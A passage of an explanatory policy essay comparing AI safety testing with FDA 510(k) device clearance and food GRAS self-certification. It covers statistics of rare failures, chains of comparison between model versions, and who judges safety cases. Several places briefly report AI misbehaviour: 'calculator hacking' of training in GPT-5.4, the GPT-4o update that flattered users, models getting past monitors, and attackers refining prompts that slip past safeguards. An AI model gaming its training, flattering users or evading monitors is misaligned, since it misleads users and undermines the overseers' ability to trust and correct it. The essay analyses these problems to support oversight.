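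*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) covers the case where the failures of a system's parts may depend on one another in any way. If the system fails only when all its parts fail, testing the parts separately is then no better than testing the whole. In the example, 3,000 clean trials of each of the three safeguards would support a failure rate of about 1 in 3,000, the same as 9,000 clean trials of the complete system.

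Copies of a single model have more in common than any of these. Patients have different bodies, so a drug that injures one in 500 of them usually injures a few at a time, and doctors may notice before everyone has taken it. (A poisoned batch, like the Massengill elixir, is an exception.) Every copy of a model has the same weights, so something new in the world could make all of them fail on the same day.

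Suppose two models each fail 3,000 times a day on average, but the first fails about that often every day, while the second fails three million times on one day in 1,000 and never on the others. A developer who ran a million prompts on a single day would have a good chance of noticing the first model's failures. The second model would have a 99.9% chance of passing, however many prompts the developer ran, because they would all sample the same day.

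### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Newer methods get more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output. When that output was a specific sentence, they could calculate its probability from the probabilities the model gave each token, without the model having to write it. They then fitted a curve to the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and extended it to a larger number of prompts.

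On this curve, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of producing harm, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, so the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would produce harm about 1.7% of the time. A tester who tried the first 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harm.

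When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were within that range 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A tenfold error is large for a safety limit, but a forecast with that error is still far more informative than a count of zero harms in testing. They never tested a forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, and a system tested on a million prompts and then given a billion a day would reach that limit on its first day.

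Another method makes rare harmful answers more common, then adjusts the estimate to account for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe and collected its harmful answers. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer one time in 10 and the original one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000, whereas an ordinary test would need 30,000 samples with no harmful answers just to rule out a higher rate.

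They also showed how much a single try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they made each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they made each request 10,000 times. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They tested only small, open models, and outsiders can't use the method on a closed model because it requires access to the model's internals.

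### Test prompts and real users

Both forecasting methods still depend on which prompts the tester chooses. A limit of 3 per million applies to prompts like those in the test, and developers usually write test prompts or select difficult ones instead of drawing them at random from real use. The limit may be too high for ordinary use if the test prompts are harsher than usual, or far too low if they leave out something that millions of people do.

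OpenAI has tried to fix this by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate after release.

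Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's working environment well enough. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

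For new kinds of misbehaviour, the study set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, the upper limit that the rule of three gives when none is found in 100,000 conversations. With a billion conversations a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times a day. The study also left out business customers, programmers who connect their own software to the model, and conversations with attached files.

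Past conversations can't represent an attacker who adapts. Suppose only one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would almost never find it, but an attacker can start from a prompt that nearly works and keep improving it. Once someone posts the successful prompt online, thousands of people can use it the same day. The failure rate for those users might be close to 100%, even if the developer's estimate for everyone else was correct. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt and left the problem to later work.

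### A catastrophe that has never happened

Suppose developers have released 100 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If the releases were comparable and independent, the rule of three would tell us with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3% per release. At 50 releases a year, a 3% risk would mean an average of one or two catastrophes a year. The clean record rules out very high risks, but it doesn't rule out lower risks that almost everyone would still consider intolerable.

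Later models are also more capable than earlier ones, so judging the next release by the whole record is like judging a high dose of a drug by patients who took a low one. And if a catastrophe would leave nobody to keep records, any surviving record will contain no catastrophe, however high the risk was.

The risk inferred from a series of tests without harm also depends on what people believed beforehand. After 100 releases without harm, two standard ways of representing complete ignorance give a risk of about 1% and about 0.5% for the next release. Someone who already had good reason to put the risk at one in a million would hardly change that estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend stating such beliefs openly, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Adding cautious upper limits together can also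 overstate the total risk. A developer that added 3% limits for ten separate dangers would report a total of 30%, although all ten risks are unlikely to be at their limits together.

A feasible test may provide little evidence about very rare harms. Suppose a model is either perfectly safe or causes a disaster once in a million uses, and an evaluator considers the two equally likely. The dangerous model would pass a test of 10,000 uses 99% of the time, so a clean result raises the evaluator's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to only about 50.25%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that, for any maximum number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety.

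Developers can count the smaller events that would have to precede a catastrophe, such as a model getting past its monitors, because these are common enough to measure. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from those counts still requires an argument, which may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are often wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Testing another million prompts without seeing harm would lower that estimate only if the tests could reveal the mistake.

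## Approval by resemblance to an earlier product

Most new medical devices reach American patients without a clinical trial. The simplest are largely exempt from review before sale. For most of the rest, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof but has to show only that its device closely resembles one already on the market.

Approving a device because it resembles an earlier one can be a sensible use of evidence. A clinical trial can easily miss a rare harm, but once doctors have implanted a device in a million people, such a harm has had many chances to appear. If a new device is similar enough, that record should apply to it too. AI developers reason similarly when they base a claim about a new model on tests of an earlier one.

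### The steps of a 510(k) review

The 510(k) route is named after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires a manufacturer to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. The FDA explains how it reviews these notifications in *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

The manufacturer first chooses a predicate, the earlier device with which the FDA will compare the new one. The predicate may be a device sold before the device amendments of May 1976, or one the FDA has since moved out of the strictest class. It may also have come through the 510(k) route itself, so predicates can form long chains.

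The manufacturer then has to show that both devices have the same intended use. A new group of patients or a new disease counts as a new use if the difference could affect safety or effectiveness in a way that comparing the devices can't adequately evaluate.

The rest of the review compares the two devices' technology. If they work in the same way, a description of the design and materials is often enough. If the materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the FDA asks whether the change raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as one legally on sale. The FDA can require clinical data for this, but the law limits it to the minimum it needs.

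Suppose a company adds a battery to a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a vein. The main question is still whether the pump delivers the dose that a nurse has set, and the company can answer it in a laboratory. A pump that set the dose itself from blood readings would raise the question of whether it sets the right dose, which never arose with the old pump.

If the FDA finds "substantial equivalence", the new device goes into the same class as its predicate and can go on sale. If the FDA rejects the comparison because the use is new or the technology raises different questions, the device goes into the strictest class and needs full approval, unless it qualifies for De Novo review, a route for novel, lower-risk devices.

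### What equivalence leaves unproved

In 1990 Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. She sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, partly over the design of the wire that connected the pacemaker to her heart. Medtronic argued that the FDA's clearance of the wire protected it from such state-law claims. In *Medtronic Inc v Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court disagreed, and quoted the appeals court's remark that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". If the older device was dangerous, its equivalent may be too. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance was not official approval, and that suggesting otherwise would break the law.

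Mondaq's *Classification When Equivalence Means Safety* notes that some lawyers think this description is out of date, because amendments in 1990 tightened the requirements for clearance. But even a careful comparison shows only that the new device is as safe as the old one, so it establishes that the new device is safe only if somebody has at some point found the old one safe.

Often nobody had evaluated the safety of the earlier product. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, to review the process. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that when officials sorted the devices of 1976 into classes, they had considered types of device and had not evaluated individual products. It concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety as long as any previously cleared device could serve as a predicate.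 It recommended that Congress replace the process, which Congress has not done. The institute's committee did not believe that unsafe devices were causing a public health crisis, but it found that the data collected after sale were too poor to reveal much about harm.

### A hip with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. Its manufacturer, DePuy, had not run a clinical study. By 2010, British records showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

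*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the predicates of a DePuy hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, which surgeons had long since stopped using because they failed so often. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (RAPS, 2013) describes a further weakness. DePuy had matched the hip's main features to different predicates, so each comparison could be accurate even though no earlier device had combined all those features.

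Metal-on-metal hip implants were in the strictest device class, but the law let older types of device in that class use the 510(k) route until the FDA required full approval for them. The FDA began requiring full approval for these implants in 2016.

The problem also affects surgical meshes. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found no public clinical data for any of eleven meshes that each had more than 100 descendants.

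A manufacturer can use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court ordered it off the market. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. They also found that devices cleared on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later, with an interval from 3.6 to 11.4.

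This doesn't prove that the predicates caused the later recalls, since a manufacturer with poor quality control might have problems with both devices. Some recalls lead only to a repair or a new warning, and the corrected device may be a good predicate. A predicate's age seems to matter less than its known defects. MedTech Dive reports that a companion study found fewer recalls among devices with older predicates, but more among those whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

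### The case for the shorter route

The best evidence for the 510(k) route is how rarely cleared devices have serious recalls. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed every device that the FDA cleared or fully approved from 2008 to 2017, for between 2 and 12 years:

| Route | Devices | Devices with a Class I recall |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 216 (0.8%) |
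| Full approval | 310 | 16 (5.2%) |

Full approval is for the most dangerous kinds of device, such as pacemakers, so the lower recall rate for 510(k) devices doesn't mean that lighter review makes devices safer. It suggests that the FDA mostly sends the riskiest devices to the stricter route. Earlier studies made the 510(k) route look worse partly because they counted recalls without adjusting for the larger number of devices it handles.

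The route also saves time and encourages competition. In 1982 the head of the FDA said that Congress apparently did not want to give companies a long monopoly on devices sold before 1976, which had never been reviewed, while their rivals went through full approval. Shapiro argues in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that the comparison is the right approach for most devices. Surgeons would learn very little from an expensive clinical trial of every new scalpel.

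### AI devices and planned updates

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled medical devices, many of them programs that help doctors read scans. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of them (96%) came through the 510(k) route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that the median review in 2024 took 151 days for 510(k) clearance and 372 days for De Novo review. About a third of the predicates that year did not use AI.

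Kim argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) that resemblance is a poor guide to how an AI system behaves. An engineer can predict a lot about a catheter from its width and material, but two neural networks with the same design and training data may learn different things. In one experiment Kim cites, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

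That objection is strong against comparing designs but weaker against comparing results. A company can run the old and new programs on the same 5,000 scans and count the errors, which no hip manufacturer could do with patients. But the scans must come from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Kim cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology systems did worse on outside data. Readers often can't check the results from public summaries. In 2024, only 49 of 168 summaries reported both how many sick patients the device caught and how many healthy ones it correctly cleared.

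*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some repeatedly. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. For generative AI, the FDA is considering an approach that relies more on direct testing. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the approach would assess a device's competency with benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use.

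Manufacturers also want to retrain their devices after clearance, and a significant change normally requires a new 510(k). Since December 2022, the FDA has had legal authority to authorise a range of future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result the updated device must achieve.

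Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it for new brands of scanner without another review, as long as the updated program still catches at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the healthy ones. An update that fails this test would need another review, as would one that extends the program to tumours, which the plan doesn't cover.

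To protect against gradual change, Congress requires the FDA to ignore updates made under the plan when another company later uses the program as a predicate. The agency must compare the new device with the version it originally reviewed. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had such a plan.

### When a frontier model counts as new

Frontier developers release new versions every few months and don't repeat every test each time. California's SB 53 requires a new report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but doesn't define the phrase, so developers largely decide for themselves whether an update needs a report.

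From October 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have been fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from further training and better elicitation. In August 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but it ran automated tests anyway to check its assumptions. Because the rule measured change from the last full assessment, not from the last release, a series of small updates would eventually trigger a new assessment.

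The policy that replaced it in February 2026 relies on regular risk reports covering Anthropic's models. Between reports, if the company judges a new model significantly more capable than those already covered, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. This is more flexible, but outsiders can no longer check the decision against a number.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

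Some system cards explicitly base their safety claims on an earlier model. When Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 does not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5, it used the stronger model as an upper limit. This argument is better than the one behind the ASR XL, provided that Anthropic had tested the stronger model directly. The argument also requires the weaker model to be no more capable in any relevant skill and to have safeguards at least as good. If a developer had offered the stronger model only to vetted customers, its safety finding for that model would not cover a weaker one that anybody could use.

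The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a 510(k) rule for AI. A developer may skip independent outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, which should keep chains of comparison short. But the code also accepts reference models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025, much as device law accepted devices already on the market in 1976.

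### How ten small steps add up

As in the uplift example, a rule that compares each model only with its predecessor lets changes accumulate, even when each one is small. Suppose the first model in a series gives harmful answers to 100 in every million test prompts, and the developer accepts each new version if it is no more than 10% worse than the one before. After ten new versions the rate can reach

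100 × 1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 259 per million,

which is about 2.6 times the original.

This is the worst case the rule allows. If each version were equally likely to get worse or better by a factor of 1.1, the typical change after ten versions would be only about 35% in either direction. But commercial pressure may push every version in the same direction, for instance if customers complain about refusals.

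Small steps are also hard to detect. The developer would need to run about 16 million prompts on each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise from 100 to 110 per million, but only about 110,000 to have the same chance of finding the rise from 100 to 259. A developer that ran 200,000 prompts on each version could easily find no significant difference between successive versions ten times in a row, and then find an obvious one when it compared the last version with the first.

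### Ways to limit the drift

The simplest remedy, as with uplift trials, is to compare every version with a fixed reference. This is easier with software than with hip implants, because a developer can keep an old model unchanged and run it again whenever a better test becomes available. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

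The reference model must have passed a direct safety assessment, or the comparison may lead back to something like the failed hips. Comparison also becomes less useful as models' abilities grow. A chatbot from 2023 can't serve as the reference for a test in which an agent runs a company's email for a week, because it couldn't do the job. As in device law's test for new technology, if a new version raises different questions of safety, the developer should have to assess it directly rather than by comparison.

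A fixed reference still needs a limit on total change. If the developer allows a rate of up to 1.5 times the original and each version is 10% worse than the last, the fourth version will pass at 1.46 times the original and the fifth will fail at 1.61. The developer could then fix the model or give it a full assessment. If the model passes, the developer will be tempted to make it the new reference, which would restart the drift from a higher level. To prevent this, the full assessment needs its own limit, which doesn't depend on any earlier model.

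A regulator could also list the changes that require new tests, such as much more training, new tools, longer periods of unsupervised work, weaker safeguards or publication of the weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommended that developers document and share the modifications they plan or can foresee, which is a step towards a change control plan. It is easy to check whether a change is on the regulator's list, but the list would miss an apparently minor update that changes the model's behaviour.

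OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The model began flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The update had passed the company's usual tests, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the numbers looked good. A change control plan with only numerical limits would also have allowed the update. The plan would have needed to treat the testers' doubts as a reason to delay, and OpenAI later said it would treat such doubts that way.

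## Agreement among qualified experts

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release, but the company released it anyway. Under American food law, such doubts can determine whether a substance needs FDA approval. A substance is exempt if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe (GRAS), but not if they seriously disagree.

### What general recognition requires

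Congress created the exemption in 1958 by leaving GRAS substances out of the definition of a food additive. It had common ingredients in mind, such as oil and vinegar, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). A two-year rat study of vinegar would have revealed little about its safety.

Under the FDA's rule in eCFR's *Food Additives*, the only views that count are those of people with scientific training and experience in judging the safety of food substances. It must be common knowledge among them that the substance is safe. A substance that people commonly ate before 1958 can qualify on that history. For anything newer, the company needs the same quantity and quality of scientific evidence as approval of an additive would require.

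Because the knowledge has to be common, the main data ordinarily have to be published, and unpublished studies can only corroborate them. If a company runs excellent animal studies on a new sweetener and keeps the results to itself, it may well have proved the sweetener safe, but the sweetener isn't GRAS because outside experts haven't seen the results. Under the written rules, the exemption is therefore harder to get than an approval, which requires the same evidence but not publication or agreement among experts.

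Following court decisions, the FDA holds that a few dissenters don't defeat general recognition but a severe conflict among experts does. Recognition can also lapse. Food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, for decades on the understanding that they were GRAS. In 2015 the FDA determined that qualified experts no longer agreed the oils were safe, because studies had linked trans fat to heart disease. The agency had estimated that removing the remaining trans fat could prevent 7,000 deaths a year.

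### How companies came to judge their own ingredients

The rule doesn't specify who decides that the experts agree. The FDA considers it impractical to list every GRAS substance. It compiled its first lists between 1958 and 1962 without a detailed review of the evidence. It later invited companies to petition for a formal ruling, but the rulings were slow. In 1997 it began replacing this process with voluntary notices, and it finalized that system in 2016. Because notice is voluntary, a company may conclude for itself that a substance is GRAS and sell it without telling the agency.

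If a company does send a notice, the FDA usually replies either that it has no questions or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion. The company can also ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, which has no legal consequences. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports that 231 of the 1,215 resolved notices ended this way. A company that expects an unfavorable reply can withdraw its notice and keep selling the substance if it still believes its own conclusion.

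Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) estimated that companies had declared about 1,000 chemicals "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) without telling the FDA. The exact number is unknown because companies don't have to report these decisions.

In a formal dispute the company still has the burden of proof, so the FDA can rule that a substance is not GRAS if it finds a lack of convincing evidence that it is. But the agency first has to discover that the substance is in food, and it rarely looks. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the FDA had asked companies for a safety decision they hadn't sent in. On that occasion, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use of caffeine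 was GRAS. The agency had affirmed caffeine as GRAS only for cola-type drinks, and none of the four companies had made a determination.

### Who made 451 safety decisions

Neltner and colleagues went through all 451 notices that companies had volunteered over those years and recorded who had judged the substance safe:

| Who made the decision | Notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 (22.4%) |
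| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer selected | 60 (13.3%) |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant selected | 290 (64.3%) |
| A standing panel selected by a third party | 0 |

The panels had 3.5 members on average, and the same people often served on them. One emeritus professor served on 128 of the 290 panels. Ten people held 43% of all the seats, while the other 206 panellists served fewer than three times on average. More than three quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten.

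The study acknowledges that its findings don't prove any decision was wrong. It examined who made the decisions, not the toxicology, and a consultant with a financial interest can still be scrupulous. It also covered only the notices that companies chose to send, which are probably the better-supported ones.

The more basic problem is that a panel chosen by the company can't show general recognition, even if every member is honest. Suppose a field has 200 qualified toxicologists, and only 20 of them think a substance is safe. The chance that three drawn at random would all approve is less than 1 in 1,000, but a company that picks its own panel can find three who approve with a few phone calls. Their agreement is evidence only of what those three think, and the rule requires recognition across the field.

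The FDA has tried to improve the panels through guidance. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) and two other groups commented on the draft, which covered bias, conflicts of interest and balance. Guidance doesn't bind companies, however, and Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) concluded in *Out of balance* that the conflicts persisted.

### The case for the exemption

Companies have several arguments for keeping the exemption. Full review can take years, and the FDA spent almost nine on olestra. If every new use of a familiar enzyme or starch needed the same review, the agency would have less time for the substances that deserve suspicion. The company also remains legally responsible. If it is wrong about an ingredient, it has been selling adulterated food and may face recalls and lawsuits.

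The industry also defends the repeat panellists. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* (2013) quotes one critic of the 2013 study, who wrote that Neltner and colleagues "should be pleased" that a former editor of a respected toxicology journal had served so often. They partly concede the point, since people who know the criteria well may make decisions that the FDA has less reason to question. But they doubt that there are too few experts to share the work more widely.

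These arguments justify exempting vinegar, and perhaps a small change to a known ingredient, but they don't justify letting a company keep its conclusion secret. A company can notify the FDA without going through a nine-year review, and the evidence is supposed to be public already.

### The attempt to end self-declared status

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore a rule that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", as Mondaq reports. The rule the agency proposed in August 2026 does less than that. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) would require companies to submit a notice for each use they consider GRAS, with seven exceptions that include old natural ingredients and uses the FDA has already considered.

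Companies would still make the decision. They could sell a substance before submitting the notice and during the FDA's review. Robert Moskow, an analyst quoted by Just Food, called the proposal "relatively accommodative to the food industry". For substances already on sale, a company could file a short form without safety data within a year. The consumer group CSPI (2026) welcomed the proposal but objected to this gap and to the lack of a clear means of enforcement. A company that ignored the rule would mainly risk moving up the FDA's list for later review.

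Under one change, a company would not have met its duty to notify if the FDA stopped evaluating its notice, even at the company's request. Companies could then no longer withdraw a notice without consequence.

The proposal is modest partly because the FDA may lack the power to do more. The agency argued for years that the law imposed no duty to notify, and in *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), AGG expects opponents to cite the agency's 2016 rulemaking in court. A trade association quoted by Nutritional Outlook (2026) questioned whether the agency had the staff to handle the extra notices without delaying products. Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026) reports that officials repeated in October that the exemption from approval would remain. The comment period closes on December 9, 2026. If the FDA issued a final rule on January 1,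 2027, companies would have until about September 2028 to comply.

### Who judges an AI safety case

Someone also has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company itself decides, so both would belong in the first row of the table of GRAS decisions.

Outside assessors have gained influence, but until recently most had little access to the models they assessed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often got only "black-box" access, meaning they could question a model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings. They also got little technical information and often had only days to work. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These limits make an assessor more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so a developer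 that restricts access also makes a reassuring report more likely. The paper proposes three levels of access, the highest of which would include the model's internals and the ability to retrain it. If reports named the level, readers would at least know how thoroughly the assessor could examine the model.

METR used nonpublic information to review Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report and a draft of the company's internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on nonpublic evidence. METR also published the original review beside the updated one and described the differences, so readers can see what changed after the company responded.

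METR tried this on a larger scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Requiring an assessor to sign such a statement is useful because it lets a developer protect a trade secret but not quietly remove the reason for an unfavourable finding.

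### The terms of the new agreements

Anthropic went further in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Before this, according to OpenAI, outside teams mostly tested early versions of its models for particular abilities. The right to ask for a delay may matter more than the right to redact, because if a critical report appears six weeks late, the model may already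 have millions of users.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for the government, which can order the bank to change what it does. METR can only publish, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

The assessors' independence is also hard to judge. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict. But Neltner and colleagues counted the hope of "being selected for more panels" as a financial interest, and an assessor whose work depends on access has a similar reason not to lose it. A conflict could also bias an assessor against a company. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

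### Licensed and hired assessors

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would add a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organization. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, this organization could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Every six months, it would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. This improves on a GRAS panel, whose report the company can withhold. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

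The developer would still choose its verifier. King, who supports the bill, argues that no developer wants a verifier that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. But a fast, cheap verifier may not be strict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

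*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies hired their own auditors to measure factory pollution. The state instead assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories.

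The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, which raises the same problem. If the developers do the hiring, most of these audits will resemble the 290 panels in the table, at least in who picked the assessor.

### How far AI experts disagree

An independent panel would help only if its members shared standards for testing and for judging harm. Toxicologists can disagree about whether a change in a rat's liver matters, but they broadly agree on how to run a feeding study and what result would count as harm. The food rule's term "competent scientists" refers to members of such a profession. AI safety has no such profession yet. In early 2026, Anthropic and METR examined much the same evidence and disagreed about whether it supported a rating of "very low".

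Experts disagree widely about the largest risks from AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The median researcher put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, and the rest gave it less.

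The answer also depends on who counts as an expert. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022 and published in full in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting other kinds of events. A regulator that wanted a low number could get one by defining "qualified" as good at forecasting. The food rule doesn't help decide which group is qualified, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

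Discussion doesn't seem to settle the disagreement. In a 2024 project by the same institute, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger spent weeks considering each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, but it is at least as likely that worry leads people to read this literature as that reading it makes them worry. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers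 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Experts disagree less about narrower questions, though their answers aren't necessarily better. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the institute checked with the test's makers, a model had already done so.

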